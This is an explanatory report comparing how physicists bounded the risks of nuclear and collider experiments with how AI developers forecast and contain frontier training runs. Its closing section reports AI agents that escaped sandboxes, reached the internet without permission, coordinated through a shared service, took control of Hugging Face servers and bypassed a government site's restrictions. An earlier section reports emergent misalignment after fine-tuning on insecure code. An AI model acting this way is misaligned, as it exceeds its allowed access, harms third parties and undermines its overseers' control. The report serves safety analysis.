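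A limit of this kind is the largest risk consistent with the evidence. The true risk may be zero, and Kent did not claim that it was as high as the limit. To judge whether a limit is reassuring on its own, he asks whether one would go ahead if the risk were exactly that large.

Even the Moon's survival is only weak evidence for the reviewers' limits on the risk. Those limits correspond to an average of one disaster over the Moon's lifetime, and at that rate the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. To be 95 per cent confident, the reviewers would have had to quote a limit three times as high.

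Kent compared these limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of serious harm below one in a million per year for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. To be equally strict about an accident that would kill everyone, a regulator would have to keep the risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. That is far below any strangelet limit the reviewers had derived from nature.

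The chance of a flaw was a problem here too. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument by Dar's group. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is far more than the risk it was meant to exclude. They also describe a gap that the experts had missed and that two other researchers found after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety by itself, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Correcting for this gave a risk limit of 10⁻¹² per year, so the gap turned out to be harmless.

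The safety case was stronger by 2008, when the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was ready to start. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth. It also gave several arguments that tiny black holes would not be dangerous. Physicists expect any such holes to evaporate at once. If they did not, electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have come to rest inside the Earth and the Sun, which show no visible effect. If the holes were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

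Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument is a backup in case the one before it fails. If two arguments were fully independent and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. Arguments from theory and from nature are rarely that independent, because working out what a cosmic ray would have done requires theory. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. That can only be the probability assuming the argument is sound, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

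### Checking a calculation in steps

Fermi's team treated its calculation as a forecast and tested it against neutron counts, which revealed the error in time. In terms of the formula, the counts greatly reduced the chance that a flaw would lead to harm, though they did little to prevent a flaw.

Monitoring a system as it approaches danger works only if the system gives some warning first, as the pile did. Nobody could have watched the atmosphere come close to igniting in the same way, and a collider that had not yet made a dangerous strangelet would look just like one that never could.

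Experimenters can still gather related evidence in stages. Ellis and colleagues used particle measurements from RHIC to argue that the LHC would produce fewer strangelets than RHIC, if strangelets exist at all. Kent thought a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have strengthened the case for RHIC in a similar way.

### Two things that nuclear calculations left out

Two later nuclear projects went wrong because their designers had left something out or given it too little weight.

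| | Expected | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B Reactor, Hanford, 1944 | About 1,500 fuel tubes would be enough for 250 megawatts | The reactor shut itself down within about a day and needed some 500 more tubes | Neutron absorption by xenon-135 |
| Castle Bravo, Bikini Atoll, 1954 | About 6 megatons | 15 megatons | Fusion fuel produced from lithium-7 |

B Reactor, the first full-scale plutonium reactor, started up at 10:48 p.m. on 26 September 1944 (Department of Energy, 2020). The next day its power faded, though nobody had tried to stop it. After the xenon had decayed, its power rose again.

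Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* that he plotted the readings overnight and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. The physicist John Wheeler then worked out the cause. Fission produces iodine-135, which turns into xenon-135 over several hours, and a xenon-135 nucleus is thousands of times more likely to absorb a slow neutron than a uranium-235 nucleus is. Fermi confirmed the explanation and calculated that more fuel would overcome the effect.

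Wheeler had warned beforehand that some fission product might poison the reaction, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. So the general mechanism was known, but nobody had measured how strongly xenon absorbed neutrons. The Chicago pile could not have revealed the problem, because xenon builds up in proportion to power, and running at half a watt for half an hour made almost none. Fermi's team had increased the size of the pile in small steps, but the xenon problem depended on power and time.

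Atomic Archive notes that DuPont had room for the extra fuel because it had enlarged the design from 1,500 tubes to 2,004, which some scientists criticised as excessive caution. In an account published by the Nuclear Museum, a DuPont physicist recalls that he and a colleague pressed for the change because they doubted the smaller reactor would reach its design power. A general margin therefore solved a problem that the calculation had missed.

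The omission did no harm partly because xenon weakens the reaction. An unknown process that strengthened the reaction could have been dangerous, and even xenon can cause trouble indirectly. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators withdrew most of the control rods partly to compensate for xenon, and this helped make the reactor unstable.

The yield prediction for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test, omitted a reaction that made the explosion stronger. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers relied on to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute little, but fast neutrons split it and produced more tritium. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says the exact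 reason for the miscalculation is still classified, so this explanation may be incomplete.

Ord and colleagues use Bravo as their example of a faulty model in a serious experiment with known high stakes. But *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that eleven days before the test, the Los Alamos designers sent the test's scientific leaders an upper limit of 15 megatons. The designers did not expect a yield that large but wanted safety planning to allow for it. The organisers kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion. The actual yield was far from the best estimate but almost exactly at the calculated upper limit.

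Fallout still overexposed about 665 Marshall Islanders to radiation and contaminated the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, because a seven-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of similar size. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which had designed the bomb, so he had some reason to play down the importance of the yield error. A smaller explosion would probably have caused lower doses, since it would have made less radioactive material. But if Kunkle and Ristvet are right, the main failure was that the upper limit applied to the size of the explosion and did not protect the islanders from fallout.

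The two cases don't give a reliable error rate, because both are famous for having gone wrong. But even if physicists had made 200 comparable first predictions by 1954, two such omissions would be an error rate of 1 in 100, ten times the rate assumed in the worked example.

### When does a bound deserve trust?

These cases suggest five conditions. The experimenters should know the mechanism that could cause harm, measure the quantities that matter, proceed in small steps that reveal an error before it does damage, limit the worst case, and have independent people check the argument. The table applies some of these conditions to the example that gave eleven in a million.

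| Change to the example | Overall risk, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| A tighter calculation, giving a bound of one in a billion | 10 |
| Better measurements and checking, making a flaw ten times less likely | 2 |
| Small steps that catch 99 in 100 flaws before they do harm | 1.1 |

Knowing how a disaster could happen tells experimenters what to calculate and what to watch. Fermi knew what would cause a runaway reaction, so he knew that a neutron counter would warn him of one. Without that knowledge, experimenters can't be confident that their instruments would give any warning.

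Measured inputs are better than assumed ones, though deliberately pessimistic assumptions can sometimes replace them, as in the atmospheric analysis. Pessimistic assumptions help only with quantities the experimenters have thought of, so pessimism about lithium-6 would not have protected anyone from a mistake about lithium-7.

The steps have to change whatever drives the danger, which may be size, power or running time. Each step also has to be smaller than the gap between the first warning and the harm, and someone has to be willing to stop. The Castle Bravo bomb test had no intermediate stage, because nobody can pause an explosion to take measurements.

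A limit on the worst case reduces the harm that could result if the rest of the safety argument is wrong. It should rest on something simpler than that argument, such as the total energy available or the distance to the nearest town. It also has to cover every serious route to harm. For example, a limit on blast damage alone would not have covered the fallout from US nuclear tests that harmed Marshall Islanders.

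Independent checking is most valuable when the checkers use different methods and have no stake in whether the experiment goes ahead. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked at CERN, which was building the collider. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the physicist Frank Wilczek had publicly called a strangelet disaster "not plausible" before he joined Brookhaven's review panel. Neither fact shows that the reviews were wrong, and few outsiders could have done the physics. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent proposed assigning someone to play devil's advocate. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that one team assess the risk and another try to demonstrate it.

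An experiment does not need to score equally well on all five. A rough calculation may be enough when the worst outcome is a wrecked machine in an empty desert, but when the worst outcome has no limit and would come without warning, the decision depends almost entirely on the argument being right. Ord and colleagues calculate that for the LHC, even if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as the safety report is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below about 0.15 per cent. They saw no evidence that could establish a figure that low.

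### Would this forbid every first experiment?

Ord and colleagues' argument applies when someone has identified a specific way for an experiment to cause great harm. This answers the objection that, because no argument is ever certain, demanding certainty would mean banning every first experiment, including harmless ones. They give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it will not destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

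*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, argues that decision-makers often have only rough and disputed probabilities but have to use them anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice. This applies to waiting as well as to experimenting. Waiting can do harm, as Compton's staff believed in 1942, and an experiment may lead to discoveries that save lives. Kent accepts that a proper comparison should count such benefits, but he points out that arguing a risk is worth taking is different from claiming that it is negligible.

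Some physicists and officials involved in the collider debate suggested that an artificial risk might be acceptable if it is smaller than comparable natural risks. An asteroid large enough to threaten human survival, for example, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Kent finds this argument unconvincing, because a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die of other causes.

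Kent concedes that stricter standards might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, but doubts they would halt science. The reply about certainty is strongest for experiments whose possible harm is local and limited, where the formula requires very little. The reply is much weaker when the harm could reach everyone, because then even a small chance of a flaw can outweigh large benefits.

No formula can settle how much risk is acceptable, or who may accept it for other people. Kent wants acceptable limits agreed in advance, the research done well before the experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment included in the debate. Otherwise, the people who want to run the experiment can choose a limit they already know they can meet.

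## What can be predicted before a frontier training run?

AI developers can predict the pretraining loss of a large run quite accurately from much smaller runs. They are worse at predicting scores on known tests, and nobody has a reliable way to predict which dangerous abilities or aims a new model will have. In 2026, AI progress also exceeded several published forecasts, including forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research.

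### Forecasting loss from small runs

The method resembles Fermi's use of exponential piles. A developer first settles on a recipe, meaning a model design, a mix of data and a training procedure. It then trains a series of small models with that recipe, each using more computing power than the last, and measures their loss on text they have never seen. Finally it fits a curve to the results and extends the curve to the planned size. This scaling law usually has the form

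L(C) = E + A × C^(−α).

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. E is the loss that no amount of computing power would get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The values of E, A and α come from the fit.

Suppose three small runs give the losses in the first three rows below, with computing power measured in multiples of the smallest run.

| Computing power | Loss | Fall from the row above |
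|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.600 | – |
| 100 | 1.100 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.850 | 0.250 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.725 | 0.125 |

Each hundredfold increase halves the part of the loss above the floor, which makes α about 0.15. The remaining falls (0.125, 0.0625 and so on) add up to 0.25, so the floor is 0.60. This exponent is realistic, since a fit that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 implies about the same value. If the third run had come out at 0.86 instead of 0.85, the forecast for the next hundredfold increase would have been about 0.745 instead of 0.725, a change twice as large as the change in the measurement. Developers reduce this sensitivity by fitting many runs instead of three.

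OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) popularized the method of predicting a large model's loss from smaller models. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, so it does not show what the company knew when it approved the run.

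A scaling law holds only for the recipe that produced it. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how much recipes improved between 2019 and 2025 by training small models with each year's public methods and data. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 recipe was about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 one. In the worked example, that would lower the loss nearly as much as making the run a hundred times larger. The runs were small and the tests fairly easy, so the figures may not carry over to the frontier. But a developer who changes the recipe has to repeat the small runs, just as Fermi's team needed a new test pile for each new grade of graphite.

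### From loss to test scores

A developer deciding whether a run is safe needs to know what the model will be able to do. OpenAI also tried to forecast this for GPT-4, using a set of programming problems. It averaged the logarithm of the success rate over the problems, which changes more smoothly than the success rate itself, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecasts were good except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. On another test, scores had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

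In 2024, Meta forecast a large Llama 3 model's score on a science test in two steps. It first predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then used the scores of earlier models to convert that probability into a percentage of questions answered correctly. The forecast spanned a roughly ten-thousandfold range of computing power and was only slightly too low.

Such successes may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed forecasts of this kind and found that test scores followed the expected simple relationship in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could change the pattern completely.

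Reinforcement learning needs a different curve, because scores on a set of tasks start low, climb and then flatten out. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted

score = S₀ + (S_max − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

S₀ is the starting score, S_max the ceiling, C_mid the amount of computing at which the model has made half its gain, and B the steepness of the curve. The researchers closely predicted the second half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours from the first half. This was progress, but it extended the curve only twofold, while the prediction of GPT-4's loss extended its curve ten thousandfold. They also found that a method that does better at small scale can have a lower ceiling, which a developer could miss by stopping the small runs too early.

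The leading developers probably have better methods than they publish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its internal forecasts of a future model's results to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Nobody outside can tell how accurate those forecasts are.

Another approach is to extend the trend of the best models so far, without considering the new model's training recipe. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and describes a projection of its trend as a naive forecast. This works while the causes of progress stay the same. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures around the time reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them with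 much more reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, built from programming tasks with tight limits on attempts and tools, showed no acceleration. So even a correct forecast of general capability can be wrong about a particular skill, depending on what developers have trained for.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger models had but smaller ones lacked, and which could not be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer, so steady improvement could look like a jump.

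Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Someone who measured only single steps would see gradual improvement even as the model went from useless to useful at the whole task.

The reply is correct about many of the tests, but harm may still arrive suddenly, because someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a network needs the whole task to work. A developer can forecast that harm by measuring how well a model performs each step, but only after working out what the steps are.

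In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that he wanted to make OpenAI's progress more transparent and help developers agree on safety standards. He reported the loss as log-perplexity, which is another name for the same measure (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

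overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) adds that major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, meaning the word or piece of a word that actually came next.

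| Model or event | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appear | below 0.80 | above 45% |
| A model begins producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

A rise of only seven points, from 40 to 47 per cent, separates GPT-4 from a model that does original mathematics. The later models also had far more reinforcement learning, so the difference may not be due to pretraining loss alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 also does not specify which abilities would appear.

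A model's aims are harder to forecast than its abilities. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can predict the words of an honest person and a liar equally well. Its behaviour as an assistant depends heavily on later training, which can have surprising side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes stating that AI should enslave humans. They discovered this by questioning the trained model, and no scaling law would have predicted it.

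### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's record for METR and fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The scaling law gives no reason to expect the loss to fall faster over time. In the worked example, each hundredfold increase in computing power brings half the improvement of the one before, so the loss should fall more and more slowly if the computing budget grows steadily. A faster fall means that OpenAI increased its computing power much more quickly, found better training recipes, or both.

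Forecasts depend heavily on which trend they assume. Starting from a model with a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months at the new rate, or in roughly three years at the old rate.

The factor of seven probably exaggerates the change, because the earlier period included a long pause. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Before that, loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. That rate was several times the average for the whole earlier period and at least half the new rate. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, also had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, so part of the fall in 2026 was a return to a loss that OpenAI had already reached at greater cost.

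gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the rest. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have applied that research in a few quick, larger runs with computing power it already had. The timing fits. This explanation also makes a prediction, because the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is now doing much of the research, the fall should continue or speed up.

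The way OpenAI measured loss may partly explain the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that its shape was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to measure with. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress in the early period, but the change came too soon to explain a sharp fall in 2026. The result could also be specific to code, because OpenAI measured loss on code and recent models train on more of it. Ivanov tested 19 open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found much the same results for code, web text and other material.

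Capability scores showed no such break in early 2026. The record score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. That is about 15 points a year, compared with the 16.6 that Ivanov gives as Epoch's trend for the best models. The difference means little because the March score alone was uncertain by two or three points. In November, Epoch found that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the earlier trend.

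### Is loss a good measure of capability?

Pachocki favors loss as a measure because, he argues, developers' many methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction is the best single guide to progress in AI. Loss also has a practical advantage over most tests because models cannot reach a perfect score. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

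Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study that popularised scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he objects to basing a capability limit on it. Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to manipulate, and a limit on it would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers held back by a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

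The evidence supports Kaplan on what loss leaves out. GPT-4o and the early OpenAI reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At Epoch's trend of 16.6 points a year, that gap is about 16 months of progress. Pretraining loss does not measure the extra reasoning a model does before answering.

Ivanov estimated this gap across 19 models. Their capability scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (52 per cent, range 35 to 75) therefore came from something other than lower loss. The leading companies' models may behave differently, but a forecast based on loss alone would miss about half of this progress, so it is a poor basis for a safety decision.

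A company can manipulate a model's loss because loss rises sharply for any text the model refuses to produce. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. An inspector would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Such manipulation matters a great deal if permission to train depends on the loss, though it matters little when a company uses the loss only for private forecasts.

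Pachocki himself acknowledges several of these problems. According to Larsen and colleagues, he concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare, that loss is not tied to tests anyone could act on, that it ignores progress after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. He and Kaplan disagree more about how much weight a safety rule should give loss than about what loss measures.

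### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important capability to predict may be skill at AI research, because a model that has it can help build a successor that may be even better at it. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. By the autumn, METR thought such a speed-up had happened.

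METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's private data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The public evidence includes Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

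*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It converts this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI alone.

Even a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, and the supply of computing power has not grown any faster. If better methods had provided half of the earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they had provided two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

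Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this estimate to perhaps ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

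The agreement between 10 and 12 is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because squaring magnifies any uncertainty. If methods had provided half of the earlier progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would correspond to 2.6 to 25 times as much labour.

The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is stronger than the evidence for why. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. The likely cause was reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's scores had a single similar speedup in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same technique later. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. Its reasons for thinking so are among the parts Anthropic removed.

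Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the labour stage is much stronger than he had believed, and the other two slightly stronger. His main doubt is about experiments, which need computing power that extra AI researchers cannot replace. METR's result counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps, but it does not test the milder view that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that the evidence for an accelerating loop "could still go either way".

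### What plays the part of k?

AI developers forecast loss with something like Fermi's precision, but there is no known loss value at which an AI system changes character the way a pile does at an effective multiplication factor of 1. Researchers who study AI feedback use a number that does have such a threshold. This number, r, is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort put into it.

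Suppose AI does all the research, hardware stays fixed, and doubling efficiency doubles the research labour. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 months | 34 months | 96 months |
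| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| 3.6 | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |

The values 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 are the low, central and high estimates of r in Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Fermi's small piles gave k to within about 0.0034, whereas these estimates of r range from a process that quickly dies out to one that soon doubles every few months. One year of data would look the same in every row. Davidson's more recent views would probably raise the estimate, but he gives no new number.

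No small experiment yet measures r the way an exponential pile measured k. An exponential pile was a column of graphite and uranium with the same lattice as the full pile, so the same physics operated in both. But a small, weak model does almost no useful AI research, so testing it shows nothing about how strong the loop will be when models do most of the research. Developers could get closer to measuring r by giving today's AI agents a fixed amount of computing power, varying how much they work, and measuring how quickly they improve small models. Even those results might mislead, because some improvements in methods may only appear at large scale, as Davidson warns.

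The same problem affects other dangerous abilities. If every small model scores zero on a task, developers have no trend to extrapolate to a larger model. They can look for a more sensitive measure, such as the success rate on each step, but they first have to know which ability to test. Fermi's team did not have this problem, because they knew they had to count neutrons.

### Do the forecasts err on the safe side?

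For safety, a forecast should overestimate how capable the next model will be, so the developer takes precautions too early. Several forecasts that mattered in 2026 were too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues had published their previous forecasts less than three months before METR's report, and even in the most aggressive of them, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November was below 4 per cent. METR had once estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or about tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold.

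These cases do not prove that forecasts are always too low, because people write more about surprises than about forecasts that came true. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easy programming problems. Still, nothing in the method makes it err on the side of safety. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a run mainly wants to know that the model will be good enough, so its cautious estimate is a low one. Fermi's team was cautious in the same way. They designed an oversized pile because they feared it would not work, so it became critical much sooner than planned.

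A safety forecast would start from the strongest model consistent with the results of the small runs, then add a margin for better reinforcement learning and for tools that make the finished model more useful. The forecast range should also be wide enough to have included past surprises. On METR's figures, a range for loss based only on data from 2022 to 2025 would have failed within months.

### Can anyone locate the threshold in advance?

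Forecasters have tried to predict when AI will take over AI research. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They had previously based this estimate on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but they were unsure which length would correspond to the threshold, or whether any finite length would. They came to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which measures how quickly the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles and extends that trend.

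In November they and their colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI would reach a later threshold, at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. The central estimates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, with most in the second half of 2027. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on METR's report or on data from the same company.

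Fermi's early readings were just as scattered, but they converged because he knew from theory which quantity would reach zero at the critical point and kept measuring it as the pile grew. Nobody has found such a quantity for AI research. Forecasters can measure the speed-up, but they have to guess how large it will be at the threshold.

It has even been hard to tell whether a company has already passed a threshold that it defined itself. Under Anthropic's safety rules, the company reaches an early-warning point when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its sale of shares in November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's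 Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had passed the warning point at the time. A rate of progress takes months to measure, so a developer could start its next run before knowing that the previous model had passed the warning point.

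## What harm could a training run itself do, and could it be stopped in time?

During pretraining a model can do almost no harm by itself, because it only predicts text. The danger grows when developers give the model tools during reinforcement learning, when its weights (the adjustable numbers that make it up) become worth stealing, and when staff start using it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions on the internet. Pausing was fairly easy, but staff at OpenAI had seen warning signs nearly eight weeks before the company shut the agents down.

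| Route to harm | When it becomes possible | Who is exposed | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on real systems during training | When training tasks give it tools | Owners of any computer it can reach, and people whose data is there | The developer can restore the model, but cannot recover leaked data |
| Someone steals the weights | As soon as a checkpoint is useful | Anyone the thief decides to harm | No |
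| Staff misuse the model, or it misbehaves while working for them | From the first internal use | The company, then the public | Partly, by cutting off access |
| The model learns a flaw that shows up later | During training, though the harm comes in use | Users and people affected by their tasks | Often, if the developer finds the flaw and still controls every copy |

### Actions during training

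In May and June 2026 OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), many of which were meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May. By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed.

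OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service without realising what the agents had been doing with it. The company then resumed testing the models' hacking skills, though some of the tests may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and by 12 July they controlled servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and began stopping the tests.

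The break-in happened during testing, so it was not strictly harm done by training, but the agents had first got onto the internet in training runs. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

OpenAI strengthened its defences in August, but on 20 September a model that it was training and evaluating got out of its sandbox again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model contacted a public chatbot while working on a research question. This matters because the sandbox was supposed to make any outside contact impossible, even though asking a chatbot for help is trivial compared with breaking into a company.

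Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems, in tests where a partner had left an internet connection open by mistake. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 did so in January 2026, so a model can do harm before its developer has finished making it. Anthropic did not discover that incident until August.

None of the affected organisations had agreed to take part in these experiments, and some learned of them late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June. The authorities heard about it in September.

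### Theft of the weights

Theft is the only serious route to harm that applies even to pretraining on machines with no tools. A thief who copies a pretrained model can do the later training privately and leave out the safeguards.

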